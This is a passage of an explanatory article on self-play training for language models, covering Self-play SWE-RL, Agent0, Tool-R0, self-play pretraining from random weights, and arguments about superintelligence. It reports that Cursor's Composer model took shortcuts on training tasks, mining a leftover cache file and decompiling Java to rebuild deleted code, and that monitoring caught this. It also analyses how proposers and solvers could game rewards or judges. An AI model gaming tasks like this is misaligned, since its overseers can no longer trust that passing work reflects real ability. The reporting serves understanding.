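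In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 101 issues as source material. Self-play raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7 to 29.1 per cent, hardly more than the variation between repeated tests. Both papers were promoting competing methods and used different models and fewer resources, so they don't refute the original result. But they suggest that it depends heavily on the starting model and the supply of repositories.

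Liang and colleagues also examined why the model learned so little. In one trial, it tried to repair each of 63 planted bugs four times. It failed every time on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on three. Identical rewards give no advantage, so the model could learn only from the other 13 bugs. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once, so at least 17 were hard rather than impossible. Training on the stronger model's repairs, together with better selection of bugs, raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 31.7, but this approach again depends on having another model to imitate.

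Bugs can also become unrealistic, because tests can show that a program is broken but not that a programmer would make that mistake. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model make any edit to short Python programs and rewarded it for bugs of suitable difficulty. The bugs became harder, but the model's ability to repair human-written bugs rose at first and then declined.

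Choi and colleagues reduced the problem with 900 reference bugs, some written by people and some by AI models. They rewarded the proposer for producing similar bugs and mixed the reference bugs into the solver's training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1 to 36.1 per cent. Most of the improvement was on bugs in AI-written code. On human-written bugs, the rate rose only from 63.7 to 65.0 per cent, a gain of fewer than two of the 127 test problems.

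### How the proposer could win without teaching anything

A chess player can win only by playing better than the opponent, but Wei and colleagues point out that a proposer has easier ways to earn reward. If it could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, it would earn close to its highest average reward whatever the solver did. Their system prevents this simple version by restoring the original test files, but the proposer could still hide a random failure in the code and scramble everything around it.

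A proposer could also settle on one kind of problem and adjust a single setting. If the solver improved at multiplying long numbers, for example, the proposer could add digits to keep the success rate at its target. The solver would keep practising multiplication and learn little else.

Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing problems on varied real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, rather than training it to be as good as possible at the self-play game. They also expect self-play to be a poor way to improve a model's communication with people, because two copies of a model could develop a language that suits only them. When they had the model write issue descriptions, the text was incoherent and repetitive. Longer training runs eventually produced gibberish, so they couldn't find out how far the method could go.

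### Agent0 and its Python tool

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng et al., 2025) starts with two copies of a base model and trains them separately. The proposer, called the curriculum agent, writes problems. The solver, called the executor agent, can write Python code while it works on an answer, read the output and continue from there. WIRED attributed Agent0 to Salesforce, Stanford and the University of North Carolina, but a version of the paper lists Google and a company called Recursive Superintelligence instead of Salesforce.

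Python helps Agent0's solver calculate, but it doesn't determine the correct answer as it does in AZR. Agent0 instead takes the most common of ten answers as correct, as R-Zero does. In the earlier example of a driver who travels out at 30 km/h and back at 60, a solver could run `(30 + 60) / 2` and get the wrong answer, 45, without any error message. Agent0 reduces the effect of such mistakes by giving less weight to questions on which fewer answers agree.

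The proposer's reward adds a bonus for tool use to R-Zero's formula:

r_propose = a · (1 − 2 · |p̂ − 0.5|) + b · min(N, 4) − repetition penalty

Here p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, N is the number of times the solver runs code, and a and b are weights. Over three rounds, the average number of code runs per problem rose from 1.65 to 2.60.

The paper reports that Agent0 improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 18 per cent in mathematics and 24 per cent in general reasoning, both in relative terms. The table gives the average mathematics scores behind the 18 per cent gain, and those for a smaller model.

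| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Base model with the Python tool | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| AZR | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero, without the tool | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0 | 52.5 | 58.2 |

In Agent0, the larger model gained 9.0 points in total, but 4.0 of them came from giving it Python, before any training. Self-play added the other 5.0, slightly less than the 5.5 it added in R-Zero, which used no tool. For the smaller model, self-play added 8.3 points in Agent0 and 6.5 in R-Zero. These results don't consistently show that having a tool makes self-play itself more effective.

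Training the proposer seems to matter much more than in AZR. With an untrained proposer, the larger model scored 46.8, below the 53.2 it scored with Python and no training. The full system improved in each of its three rounds, but it could still decline later, since R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model did not decline until its fourth.

### Tool-R0 and calls to other programs

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, apply self-play to a broader range of tools. A tool in this sense is a function that a model can call, such as one that searches for flights. The proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call. For the request "Find a flight from Rome to Oslo on 3 May", the correct call might be:

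```python
find_flight(origin="Rome", destination="Oslo", date="3 May")
```

A program compares the solver's tool call with the proposer's and gives partial credit for the right tool, fields and values. No search takes place.

The proposer's answer can be wrong, so a program first checks that the tool is one of those available, that no required field is missing and that the values appear in the request. A call that swapped Rome and Oslo would still pass these checks. Tool-R0 therefore also has the solver rate how much sense each task makes, and keeps only tasks on which the solver's attempts consistently agree with the proposer's answer. This filters out some mistakes, but not ones that both models make.

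Acikgoz and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on five tests of tool use rose from 24.85 to 47.84 per cent. The same model scored between 43.60 and 46.06 per cent when trained on each of four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, which they describe as human expert data.

The five scores listed for Tool-R0 average 47.29, not the reported 47.84, which cuts its lead over the best rival from 1.8 points to 1.2. Tool-R0 came first only on SealTool, where it scored 83.00 and the best rival scored 72.78. On each of the other four tests, at least one of the existing collections gave a better result.

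Larger models gained less. Tool-R0 raised the scores of two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, by only about 4 to 5 points. But both had started from higher scores, and the Qwen model was still improving after five rounds, while the smaller models peaked at around the third.

With an untrained proposer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about three-quarters of its gain, similar to the four-fifths in AZR. But when the proposer and solver shared parameters, it kept only a quarter. Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that the two roles interfere with each other. Zhao and colleagues suspected the same in AZR.

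### What people supply to the three systems

| Human input | Self-play SWE-RL | Agent0 | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Set of tasks | Written issues removed; repositories kept | Removed | Removed, though people choose the subject areas |
| Reference answers | Removed | Replaced by a vote | Replaced by the proposer's answers |
| Verifier or environment | Kept; the model selects from existing tests | Kept | Kept |
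| Training design | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Test problems used to choose the design | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Self-play SWE-RL still uses human-written repositories as its main input. Wei and colleagues emphasise that it needs no human-labelled tests, and nobody tells the model which tests exist or how to run them. But the test files the model selects must already be in the repository, so the verifier still depends largely on tests that programmers wrote. The original code also guarantees that every planted bug has a solution.

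Wei and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength. They argue that someone who learned only by experimenting with a Python interpreter, as AZR does, could master the language but would never discover the knowledge in real software projects.

Only Agent0 starts from base models. Tool-R0 describes its method as learning "from scratch", but its models had already been trained to follow instructions.

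### Evidence from leading laboratories

There is no good public evidence that leading laboratories train their main models on tasks the models set for themselves. Self-play SWE-RL shows that Meta's researchers were interested in the idea, but it was an experiment on a fairly small model.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar method for SIMA 2, a research agent that plays video games. After learning from human demonstrations, SIMA 2 can practise in unfamiliar games without further human data. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, sets the tasks and estimates how well the agent has done, so the method relies on a learned judge.

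The closest example in a commercial product comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's coding model, Composer, began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as training continued. For some of these, an agent deleted a feature from a real codebase, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the existing tests. This closely resembles the code removal in Self-play SWE-RL, but Cursor does not specify whether Composer itself deleted the features. Composer was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

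Composer also learned to take shortcuts on the tasks. In one case it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how a deleted function had been declared. In another it decompiled Java files, turning them back into readable code, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring software. The tests could not have caught them, because they check only what the finished code does, not how the model produced it.

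## Training from random weights with no human text

All the language systems described so far start from a model already trained on human text, as AZR starts from Qwen. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text too. They started with two small networks whose parameters were random, as AlphaZero's were, and trained them only on sequences the pair generated. One of the networks became better at predicting real text, images, music and speech.

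The researchers, most of them at Tel Aviv University and Stanford, posted the paper in September 2026, and Tel Aviv University publicised it on 4 November. Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli researchers develop AI self teaching method without human-generated data* had bold headlines, but both articles also reported the method's main limitation, that it can't teach a model facts about the world.

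### Two untrained networks and a tiny language

The first network is the proposer. It writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions, each a single character:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` and `<` | Move to the next or the previous memory cell |
| `+` and `-` | Add or subtract 1 in the current cell |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the instructions in between until the current cell is 0 |
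| `.` | Output the number in the current cell |
| `,` | Read a random number into the current cell |

For example, `+++[>+.<-]` sets the first cell to 3 and uses it as a counter. On each pass through the loop, the program adds 1 to the second cell, outputs that cell's value, and subtracts 1 from the counter, so the output is 1, 2, 3. Each cell holds one byte, a number from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0.

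This language is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. Cowsik and colleagues chose it because it can produce every kind of pattern a program could generate, without favouring the kinds that people consider useful.

Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops any program that takes too long. Even an untrained proposer therefore writes programs that run.

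The second network, the learner, takes the place of AZR's solver. At each point in a program's output, it assigns a probability to every possible next byte, as a language model does with tokens in pretraining. It needs no separate verifier because the next byte in the output is the right answer.

In each round, the machine runs new programs, old ones, and slightly altered copies of successful ones. The learner trains on the outputs, and the proposer earns a reward for each program. A penalty keeps the proposer close to a fixed preference for short programs, in which each extra instruction makes a program 19 times less likely. The preference comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which gives more weight to patterns that a short program can produce.

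### Why difficulty is the wrong reward

AZR rewards its proposer for problems that the solver usually gets wrong. Cowsik and colleagues considered a similar reward, based on how hard an output is to predict, but a proposer could earn it too easily. For example, the program `+[>,.<]` outputs random numbers until the machine stops it. These are as hard to predict as any output can be, but the learner gains nothing from trying to predict them. Early curiosity-driven agents had the same problem with a screen of random static.

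The researchers instead reward programs that build on what the learner has recently managed to learn. In round 1,000, for instance, they compare the learner with its own state in round 500 and note how far each parameter has moved. They then work out how training on a new output would push each parameter. The reward is

r_propose = | Σ wᵢ · pᵢ · mᵢ |

Here mᵢ is how far parameter i has moved since the halfway point, pᵢ is the push from the new output, and wᵢ is a weight that is larger for parameters that have recently received weak pushes. The reward is large when the pushes are in the same direction as the movement. Cowsik and colleagues call this a learning-progress reward.

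Suppose a learner has only two parameters, which have moved by 3 and 1, and that both weights are 1:

| Program's output | Push on the two parameters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Random bytes | 1 and −3 | 0 |
| A new pattern that extends an old one | 2 and 1 | 7 |

Training on random bytes changes the parameters in a different direction each time, so the changes rarely align with the learner's progress. Patterns the learner has already mastered barely change the parameters, which also discourages the copying that ruined the first reward in *CompassPlay*.

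The formula drops the sign of the total, so a push of −2 and −1, which would undo recent learning, also earns 7. Cowsik and colleagues found this version better overall. A version that kept the sign did better on text and C code but worse on the other natural data.

### Predictions improve with more computing

Cowsik and colleagues measured the learner's loss in bits per byte. A learner that gives the correct next byte a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 bytes has a loss of 8. They tested learners of several sizes on real data, without any further training, and fitted this curve to the best result at each level of computing:

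L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing, E is the floor that the loss approaches, and the exponent α controls how fast the loss falls toward that floor. The table gives the exponents, the effect of ten times as much computing, and the exponents that other researchers found for models trained directly on each kind of data.

| Data | Exponent from self-play | Cut in the loss above the floor from 10 times the computing | Published exponent from real data |
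|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 25% | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145 | 14–28% | 0.065–0.10 |
| Recorded speech | 0.141–0.260 | 28–45% | 0.12–0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | 44% | – |
| C code | 0.116 | 23% | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 63% | 0.01–0.06 |

A higher exponent means faster improvement, but self-play can still end up with far worse predictions than training on real text, which has a much lower floor. The exponents are also imprecise. The two for photographs come from the same kind of images with the bytes arranged differently, yet one is more than twice the other.

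The DNA exponent is high partly because early gains on DNA are easy. The data use only eight of the 256 possible byte values, and a model can lower its loss from 8 bits to 3 by learning which eight, without learning anything about genes.

Fitting the curve to only the best results also hides runs in which more computing didn't help. Each curve ends where Cowsik and colleagues found no larger run with a lower loss, so the curves can't show that improvement would continue.

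The loss on text is still high. A learner with 1 million parameters reached 5.34 bits per byte, which leaves it as uncertain as a choice among about 40 equally likely bytes. Larger learners did better. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) reports that, across six written languages, predicting from byte frequencies alone gives a loss of about 5 bits per byte. The small learner therefore predicts text no better than a table of byte frequencies would, though it has to work out the frequencies from the passage it is reading.

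The learner's most impressive skill is picking up a rule from examples. In one test it receives a sequence such as

0, 7, 12, 19, 0, 200, 100, 44, 0, 31, 5, ?

Each 0 starts a new example. The third number is the sum of the previous two, wrapping round to 0 after 255, so 200 and 100 give 44, and the answer is 36. After about four examples the learner starts getting half of the sum's binary digits right, and by about eight it gets the other half too. With enough examples, it also learns to reverse a string, look up an entry in a list of pairs, and follow a stack (where the last item in is the first out), and is almost always right on these three tasks.

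### What the proposer contributes

The proposer matters much more here than in AZR, where most of the gain remained when the researchers stopped training the proposer. Cowsik and colleagues compared several versions of the 1-million-parameter system, and the table gives each version's loss in bits per byte.

| Version | Text | Melodies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
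| Rewards shuffled among the programs in a round | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
| Learner compared only with its state one round earlier | 6.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| Reward for how much the learner's loss actually fell | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| Random programs, no proposer | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
| Reward reversed | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

Learners trained on random programs barely improved on text, where guessing gives a loss of 8. Their losses also fell much more slowly with added compute in the larger experiments. Random search rarely finds a useful pattern, even though a universal language contains all of them.

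The results with shuffled rewards are harder to explain. Shuffling removes the link between a program and its reward, so the rewards no longer indicate which programs were good. The system still keeps about three-quarters of its full advantage over random programs on text, and more than a third on photographs. Cowsik and colleagues stress how much worse this version is than the full system, but the size of the remaining advantage suggests that much of the benefit comes from other parts of the design, perhaps from training the proposer repeatedly on its own programs.

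A separate experiment gives better evidence that the proposer improves. The researchers collected programs from different stages of its training and trained new learners on each collection. Learners trained on collections that included later programs were better at predicting real text, audio and images.

By round 512, the proposer had written programs that output a Fibonacci-type sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, as well as geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers also drew 164 million random programs and found none of these sequences, which implies that producing each type by chance would take more than 53,000 rounds on average.

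The gap may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers searched the programs from several training runs together. An arithmetic sequence, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, turned up in round 0, before any learning, although a single run should take about 105 rounds to produce one by chance. On the other hand, they saved programs only every 256 rounds, so the other sequences may have appeared earlier than recorded.

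Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on strings generated by random grammars. Each grammar is a small set of rules for building strings, such as "replace X with aXb or ab", which produces ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code, which have a similar nested structure, but much worse on images, music and speech. Of the rule-learning tasks, they did well only at looking up pairs. A person who knows that the goal is language can therefore design better training data than this proposer finds by itself.

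### Universal structure and facts about the world

A network can get better at predicting English without training on any English text. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns found in many kinds of data, such as repetition, nesting and counting. Contingent information is specific to one source, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France.

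If a document contains the phrase "the capital of France is" twice, a learner that has mastered copying can predict that the second instance will end the same way as the first. But it can't predict "Paris" the first time, however many programs it has trained on, because using more computing to generate examples of copying doesn't supply the fact.

The researchers express this by splitting the usual formula for a model's loss:

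L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information in the training data, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. Ordinary pretraining increases both D_c and D_u. Self-play increases only D_u, so the B term stays constant and raises the floor on the loss. The formula is only a rough guide, because it gives an infinite loss when the training data contains no contingent information (D_c = 0).

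Cowsik and colleagues note that the exponents from self-play are similar to those from real data. They cautiously infer that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more human text. If so, computation could in principle replace some of that text. The evidence is thin, because the published exponents come from much larger models and different datasets, and the DNA exponent differs at least sevenfold. Two curves can also fall at similar rates for different reasons.

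Yoav Levine, who led the work, thinks it refutes the old assumption that a model needs huge amounts of real data before it can learn anything useful, according to a Dutch news report, WATTBA's *AI leert voorspellen van zelfbedachte oefeningen, zonder echte data* (2026). His claim is reasonable if following a rule from a few examples counts as useful, but the learner has not done anything with language that a user would want.

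### A head start for ordinary training

Self-play may be more practical as a warm-up for training on real data. The researchers trained a 24.4-million-parameter learner from self-play on real data, alongside an identical network that started from random parameters. The self-play learner needed 320 million tokens to finish training on environmental sounds, while the other network needed 496 million. On photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The self-play learner was also ahead throughout training on text, but by the end the gap had shrunk a lot on all three kinds of data.

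These savings leave out the compute used for self-play, which the researchers treat as a one-time requirement because the same learner can be the starting point for many models. A self-play run was allotted 34 billion tokens, while the saving on sounds was 176 million tokens. By that measure, a developer would have to reuse the learner nearly 200 times to save as many tokens as the run was allotted, without counting the compute used by the proposer.

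Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) give further reasons for caution in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They tested other kinds of warm-up data, including nested brackets and grids of symbols that change according to a random rule. When the warm-up and ordinary training shared a fixed computing budget, the model never reached a lower loss on text than when the whole budget was used for text. This held even with only 100 million tokens of text, which the model had to train on several times.

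They also reproduced an earlier success, in which a warm-up on symbol grids improved a model's predictions by 5.4 per cent. But changing the scale of some of the random starting parameters improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the warm-up's advantage disappeared. When the warm-up was added to the full text budget, it still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion.

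Stern and colleagues did not test self-play, whose programs may provide better practice than brackets or grids. But Cowsik and colleagues used only 255 million tokens of text in their warm-up experiment. In Stern's experiments, the benefit persisted with a smaller amount of text and disappeared with a larger one. Cowsik and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both networks but report no test of different scales for the starting weights, so an ordinary network with a better starting scale might have closed some of the gap.

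*PRECOCIAL* (2026), by Gu, Payani and Ellis, is more favourable, and calls self-play pretraining the method most closely related to its own. Gu and colleagues have Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly rewrite a program that generates practice data. They keep a new version only if it helps a tiny network, with 0.69 million parameters, learn a chosen kind of real data. The best programs beat several hand-designed ones, though the lead shrank as the networks trained longer on real data. Unlike self-play pretraining, this approach depends on human data, because Claude learned from human text and they use real data to choose between versions.

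### Practice data without a proposer

A network can learn something from random computation even if nothing adapts the computation to the network. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random numbers through randomly chosen computations and trained models on the results. Cowsik and colleagues call this the closest earlier experiment to theirs. Bloem's models also became better at predicting unseen real data as they grew.

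Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich have since taken a hand-built approach much further, training a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens from small random systems. Each system has a few dozen linked variables, some of which change at every step and others only every second, fourth or eighth step. Eight of the variables each supply one bit of a byte. Every training sequence comes from a new system, so the model can't memorise the rules and has to infer them from the sequence so far.

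The model then read up to a million bytes of Wikipedia in each of six languages, with its parameters fixed. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. On source code, it reached 1.54 bits, compared with 2.40 for the compression program gzip.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich did not compare their model with self-play. Their model is at least twelve times larger than any of Cowsik and colleagues' learners, and its context is a million bytes, compared with about 4,000 for the learners. The results therefore don't establish which kind of training is better. They do show that a model can predict text well without a proposer or any text in training. But the model learns each language from the million bytes in its context, so it still needs human text to make those predictions.

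### What people still supply

Self-play pretraining removes three of the six human inputs: the pretraining text, the set of tasks and the reference answers. People still designed the machine that runs the programs, and they added ten instructions to the basic eight as shorthand for steps that human programmers often use, such as clearing a cell. The added instructions seemed to make self-play more efficient in early trials. The comparison with random programs is still fair, because those programs could use the same instructions.

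Humans also designed the training. Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning-progress reward after trying several others on small models. For each model size, they also tuned the learning rates, the number of programs per round and the strength of the penalty for straying from short programs.

The researchers chose those settings using the learner's average loss on web text and DNA. They did not train the parameters directly on either, but human text still helped shape the training, so it counts as the sixth input. The results on images, music and speech are cleaner evidence that the skills transfer, because the researchers did not use those data to choose the settings.

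All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a two-hundredth the size of AZR's 7-billion-parameter models. No test required them to write a sentence, answer a question or follow an instruction in words. Cowsik and colleagues think larger models may need a richer programming language that lets the proposer reuse pieces of earlier programs. They also suggest starting self-play from a model already trained on natural data, to see if it can keep improving once that data runs out.

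## Could self-set problems lead to superintelligence?

So far, only arguments, not experiments, support the idea that models could reach superintelligence by setting their own problems. Superintelligence here means the ability to do a wide range of tasks better than any person can, as defined in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). AlphaZero is far better than people at chess, but it isn't superintelligent by this definition because it can only play board games.

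### The argument in four steps

Zilong Zheng's remark to WIRED about superintelligence was brief, but the AZR paper contains a fuller argument. Zhao and colleagues never set it out formally. It has four steps:

1. Once an AI system is beyond human level, problems that people set will teach it little.
2. A model can set itself problems at the edge of its ability, and make them harder as it improves.
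3. An environment such as a Python interpreter can check the answers, however capable the model becomes.
4. The model can therefore keep improving after it has overtaken people.

An abduction problem shows how steps 2 and 3 could work:

```python
def f(a, b):
    a, b = int(a), int(b)
    return a * b if a > 1 and b > 1 else 0
```

Given the output 8,051, the solver has to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give it. The only answer is 83 and 97. The proposer can create such a problem by multiplying two primes, and Python can check an answer with one multiplication. But finding the primes gets much harder as they get longer, and no known method for ordinary computers could do it in practice for two 500-digit primes. So problems in Python can be far beyond human ability and still have answers that a computer can check.

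However, a model that practised factoring larger and larger numbers might learn little else. Zhao and colleagues say in their general description of the approach that the proposer's reward should measure how much the model would improve by solving a problem. AZR uses the solver's failure rate as a substitute, even though a hard problem can teach the model little.

Step 1 is doubtful, because people can state problems they can't solve. But the conclusion doesn't depend on step 1, which gives a reason to want self-set problems. Steps 2 and 3 are meant to show that such problems would work.

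Even if self-set problems work, a model can improve forever without passing a certain level. If it gains 5 points in the first month, and half the previous month's gain in each month after that, its total gain will never exceed 10 points. Nothing in the argument guarantees that the limit is above human level.

### The era of experience

Zhao and colleagues end their paper with the words "welcome to the era of experience", the title of an essay by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that when AI moved from games to language, it became able to do many things instead of one, but lost the ability of programs like AlphaZero to discover knowledge for themselves, because language models depend on what people already know. They expect the next systems to have both abilities by learning mainly from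 their own experience.

One of Silver and Sutton's reasons is that if an expert rates an agent's plans before anyone tries them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert wrongly dismisses. They would instead base the reward on what happens after the agent acts. For example, a health assistant's reward could depend on changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep.

Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

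Silver and Sutton list four ways future agents will differ from language models. AZR clearly differs in only one of these ways, and only within Python.

| Expected change | AZR |
|---|---|
| The agent learns from one continuous stream of experience, over months or years | No; it treats each problem separately |
| It acts in the world and observes the results | No; it only writes and analyses short programs |
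| Its rewards come from the environment, not from people's opinions | Yes; Python determines which answers are right |
| It can plan and reason in ways that people don't | Mostly no; it reasons in ordinary language and code |

The missing contact with the world is a serious gap. Silver and Sutton warn that without it, even a sophisticated agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's physics for everything, and people got beyond Newton by running experiments. Python can't provide this kind of correction. Suppose the proposer writes this program:

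```python
def boiling_point(altitude):
    return 100 - altitude / 100
```

For an altitude of 3,000 metres, the program returns a boiling point of 70 degrees Celsius. Water boils at about 90 degrees there, but AZR would reward the solver for answering 70, because Python only checks the answer against the program's output.

### Discoveries that keep coming

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that a superintelligence must be open-ended, which means that it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. They define both terms from the point of view of an observer who studies what a system has produced so far and tries to predict what it will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product of time T after studying everything up to time t. The system is novel if

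for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first line means that something harder to predict will always come later. The second means that studying more of the past always helps with prediction. The made-up errors below meet both conditions because they rise from left to right and fall from top to bottom.

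| Observer has studied | Error for day 20 | Error for day 30 | Error for day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 days | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 15 days | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended by this definition because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and the players improved by studying them. But the researchers add that self-play in one game can't produce discoveries that combine ideas from several fields.

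"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" describes AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. AdA kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off, which the paper attributes to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. Python allows far more variety than AdA's world, but AZR can practise only on programs that its model is likely to write. Those programs became more complex and varied during training, but 500 rounds are too few to tell whether this would have continued.

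Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues treat human data as part of the solution. They argue that models trained on human text have learned something of what people find interesting, which can guide the search towards useful discoveries. If they are right, AZR's dependence on a pretrained model is an advantage.

### Schaul's three conditions

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) examines how far a system could improve with no new information from outside. Tom Schaul, who also worked on the open-endedness paper, imagines an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who judges its performance. The observer can't influence the system, so the agent has to learn from a substitute for the observer's judgement, such as a reward that a program calculates. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability if it has suitable feedback, broad enough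 coverage and enough scale.

Schaul gives the example of an imaginary system for proving the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each new proof that passes the check. It can also write its own lemmas, smaller results that help to prove larger ones, and it accumulates reusable lemmas until it can prove the hypothesis. SGS works in a similar way but appeared to be heading for a plateau. The hypothesis was still unproved when Schaul wrote, and the proof of November 2026 came from a mathematician, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude rather than from a closed system.

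#### Feedback

The feedback must match what the observer wants, and must continue to match it as the agent improves. As Schaul points out, reinforcement learning can change an agent's behaviour to fit the feedback, but it can't correct the feedback itself. AZR's solver gets exact feedback, but only about code, which may not be enough for an observer who wants generally capable and safe models. Although Python checked the answers correctly, AZR training made the plain 14-billion-parameter model worse at writing short functions, even as it improved the model overall, and safety scores fell in other AZR models.

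The proposer's feedback is the solver's failure rate, which is a weaker guide. AZR was also not a completely closed system, because Zhao and colleagues used human-written tests to choose between designs.

#### Coverage

An agent that generates its own training data must keep practising on everything the observer cares about. Accurate feedback doesn't guarantee this, because a reward for an excellent solution has no effect if the agent never finds one.

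AZR's three problem types limit its coverage, as does what its base model tends to write. It also rejects programs whose output depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues hope to include such programs later, and suggest moving beyond Python to the web, formal mathematics, simulated worlds or the real world. Formal mathematics would keep the feedback exact. The web and the real world would provide much broader coverage, but AZR would often have no exact way to check an answer there.

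#### Scale

Schaul sees scale as a temporary obstacle because he assumes computing power will keep growing. AZR's 500 rounds were a small test compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. But more training helps only if the feedback and coverage remain good, and R-Zero got worse after three rounds.

Learning from the real world would also take far longer. AZR's solver trains on 96,000 answers, each of which Python can usually check in a fraction of a second. If each check were a one-day experiment, running them one after another would take about 260 years, and 1,000 laboratories in parallel would still need three months. Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

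### Why self-play might overtake people

An exact verifier doesn't have to be as capable as the model it checks, and it doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. The rules of Go determine the winner of a superhuman game as easily as that of a beginner's game, and Python and Lean can likewise check a strong model's answers as easily as a weak one's. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker teacher guides a stronger learner. Such a teacher may no longer be able to follow what the learner is doing.

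AZR improved larger models more than smaller ones. This is limited evidence, but if the trend continued, self-play would most help the strongest models, which have no better model to imitate.

For subjects that have no exact verifier, Schaul proposes that people design many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own reliable score. A single scoring rule for all good uses of language would be very hard to write. AZR's three problem types are games in this sense, and SpyRL's hunt for the spy is a game for writing. A separate critic would decide which games to keep based on whether they had helped, which should be easier than judging every answer.

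Eventually the model could invent the games as well. Schaul acknowledges that nobody knows how to give it reliable feedback on inventing games, and that rewarding learning progress may not be enough.

### Why it might not

For most work that people value, no program can check the result. A program can confirm that a contract contains certain clauses, but not that it is fair. Another model could be trained to judge such work, but Schaul warns that the model being judged can exploit the judge's mistakes, especially when its answers differ from those the judge was trained on. Self-play makes this more likely because the proposer keeps writing new kinds of problem.

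Even a fairly accurate judge can be vulnerable. Suppose it gives full marks to 1 per cent of bad answers, and that its mistakes are independent. If the solver makes 100 bad attempts, the chance that at least one gets full marks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Training then makes similar answers more common, so the judge's mistakes become more frequent.

Silver and Sutton would rely on real outcomes instead, such as exam results for a language tutor. But a tutor could raise exam results by drilling past papers without teaching the student to hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton would therefore let users say whether they are satisfied and adjust the reward accordingly. They accept that this can't guarantee good behaviour, and people would again be supplying part of the feedback.

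AZR improved at mathematics after practising on code, which suggests that skills can transfer from one subject to another. However, the mathematics problems in its tests also have exact answers, so this is only weak evidence that skills would transfer to fields like medicine or law. The four-step argument makes it plausible that self-play could produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians, but it gives much less reason to expect broader superintelligence, particularly since self-play can't supply new facts about the world.

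### Ineffable Intelligence and its critics

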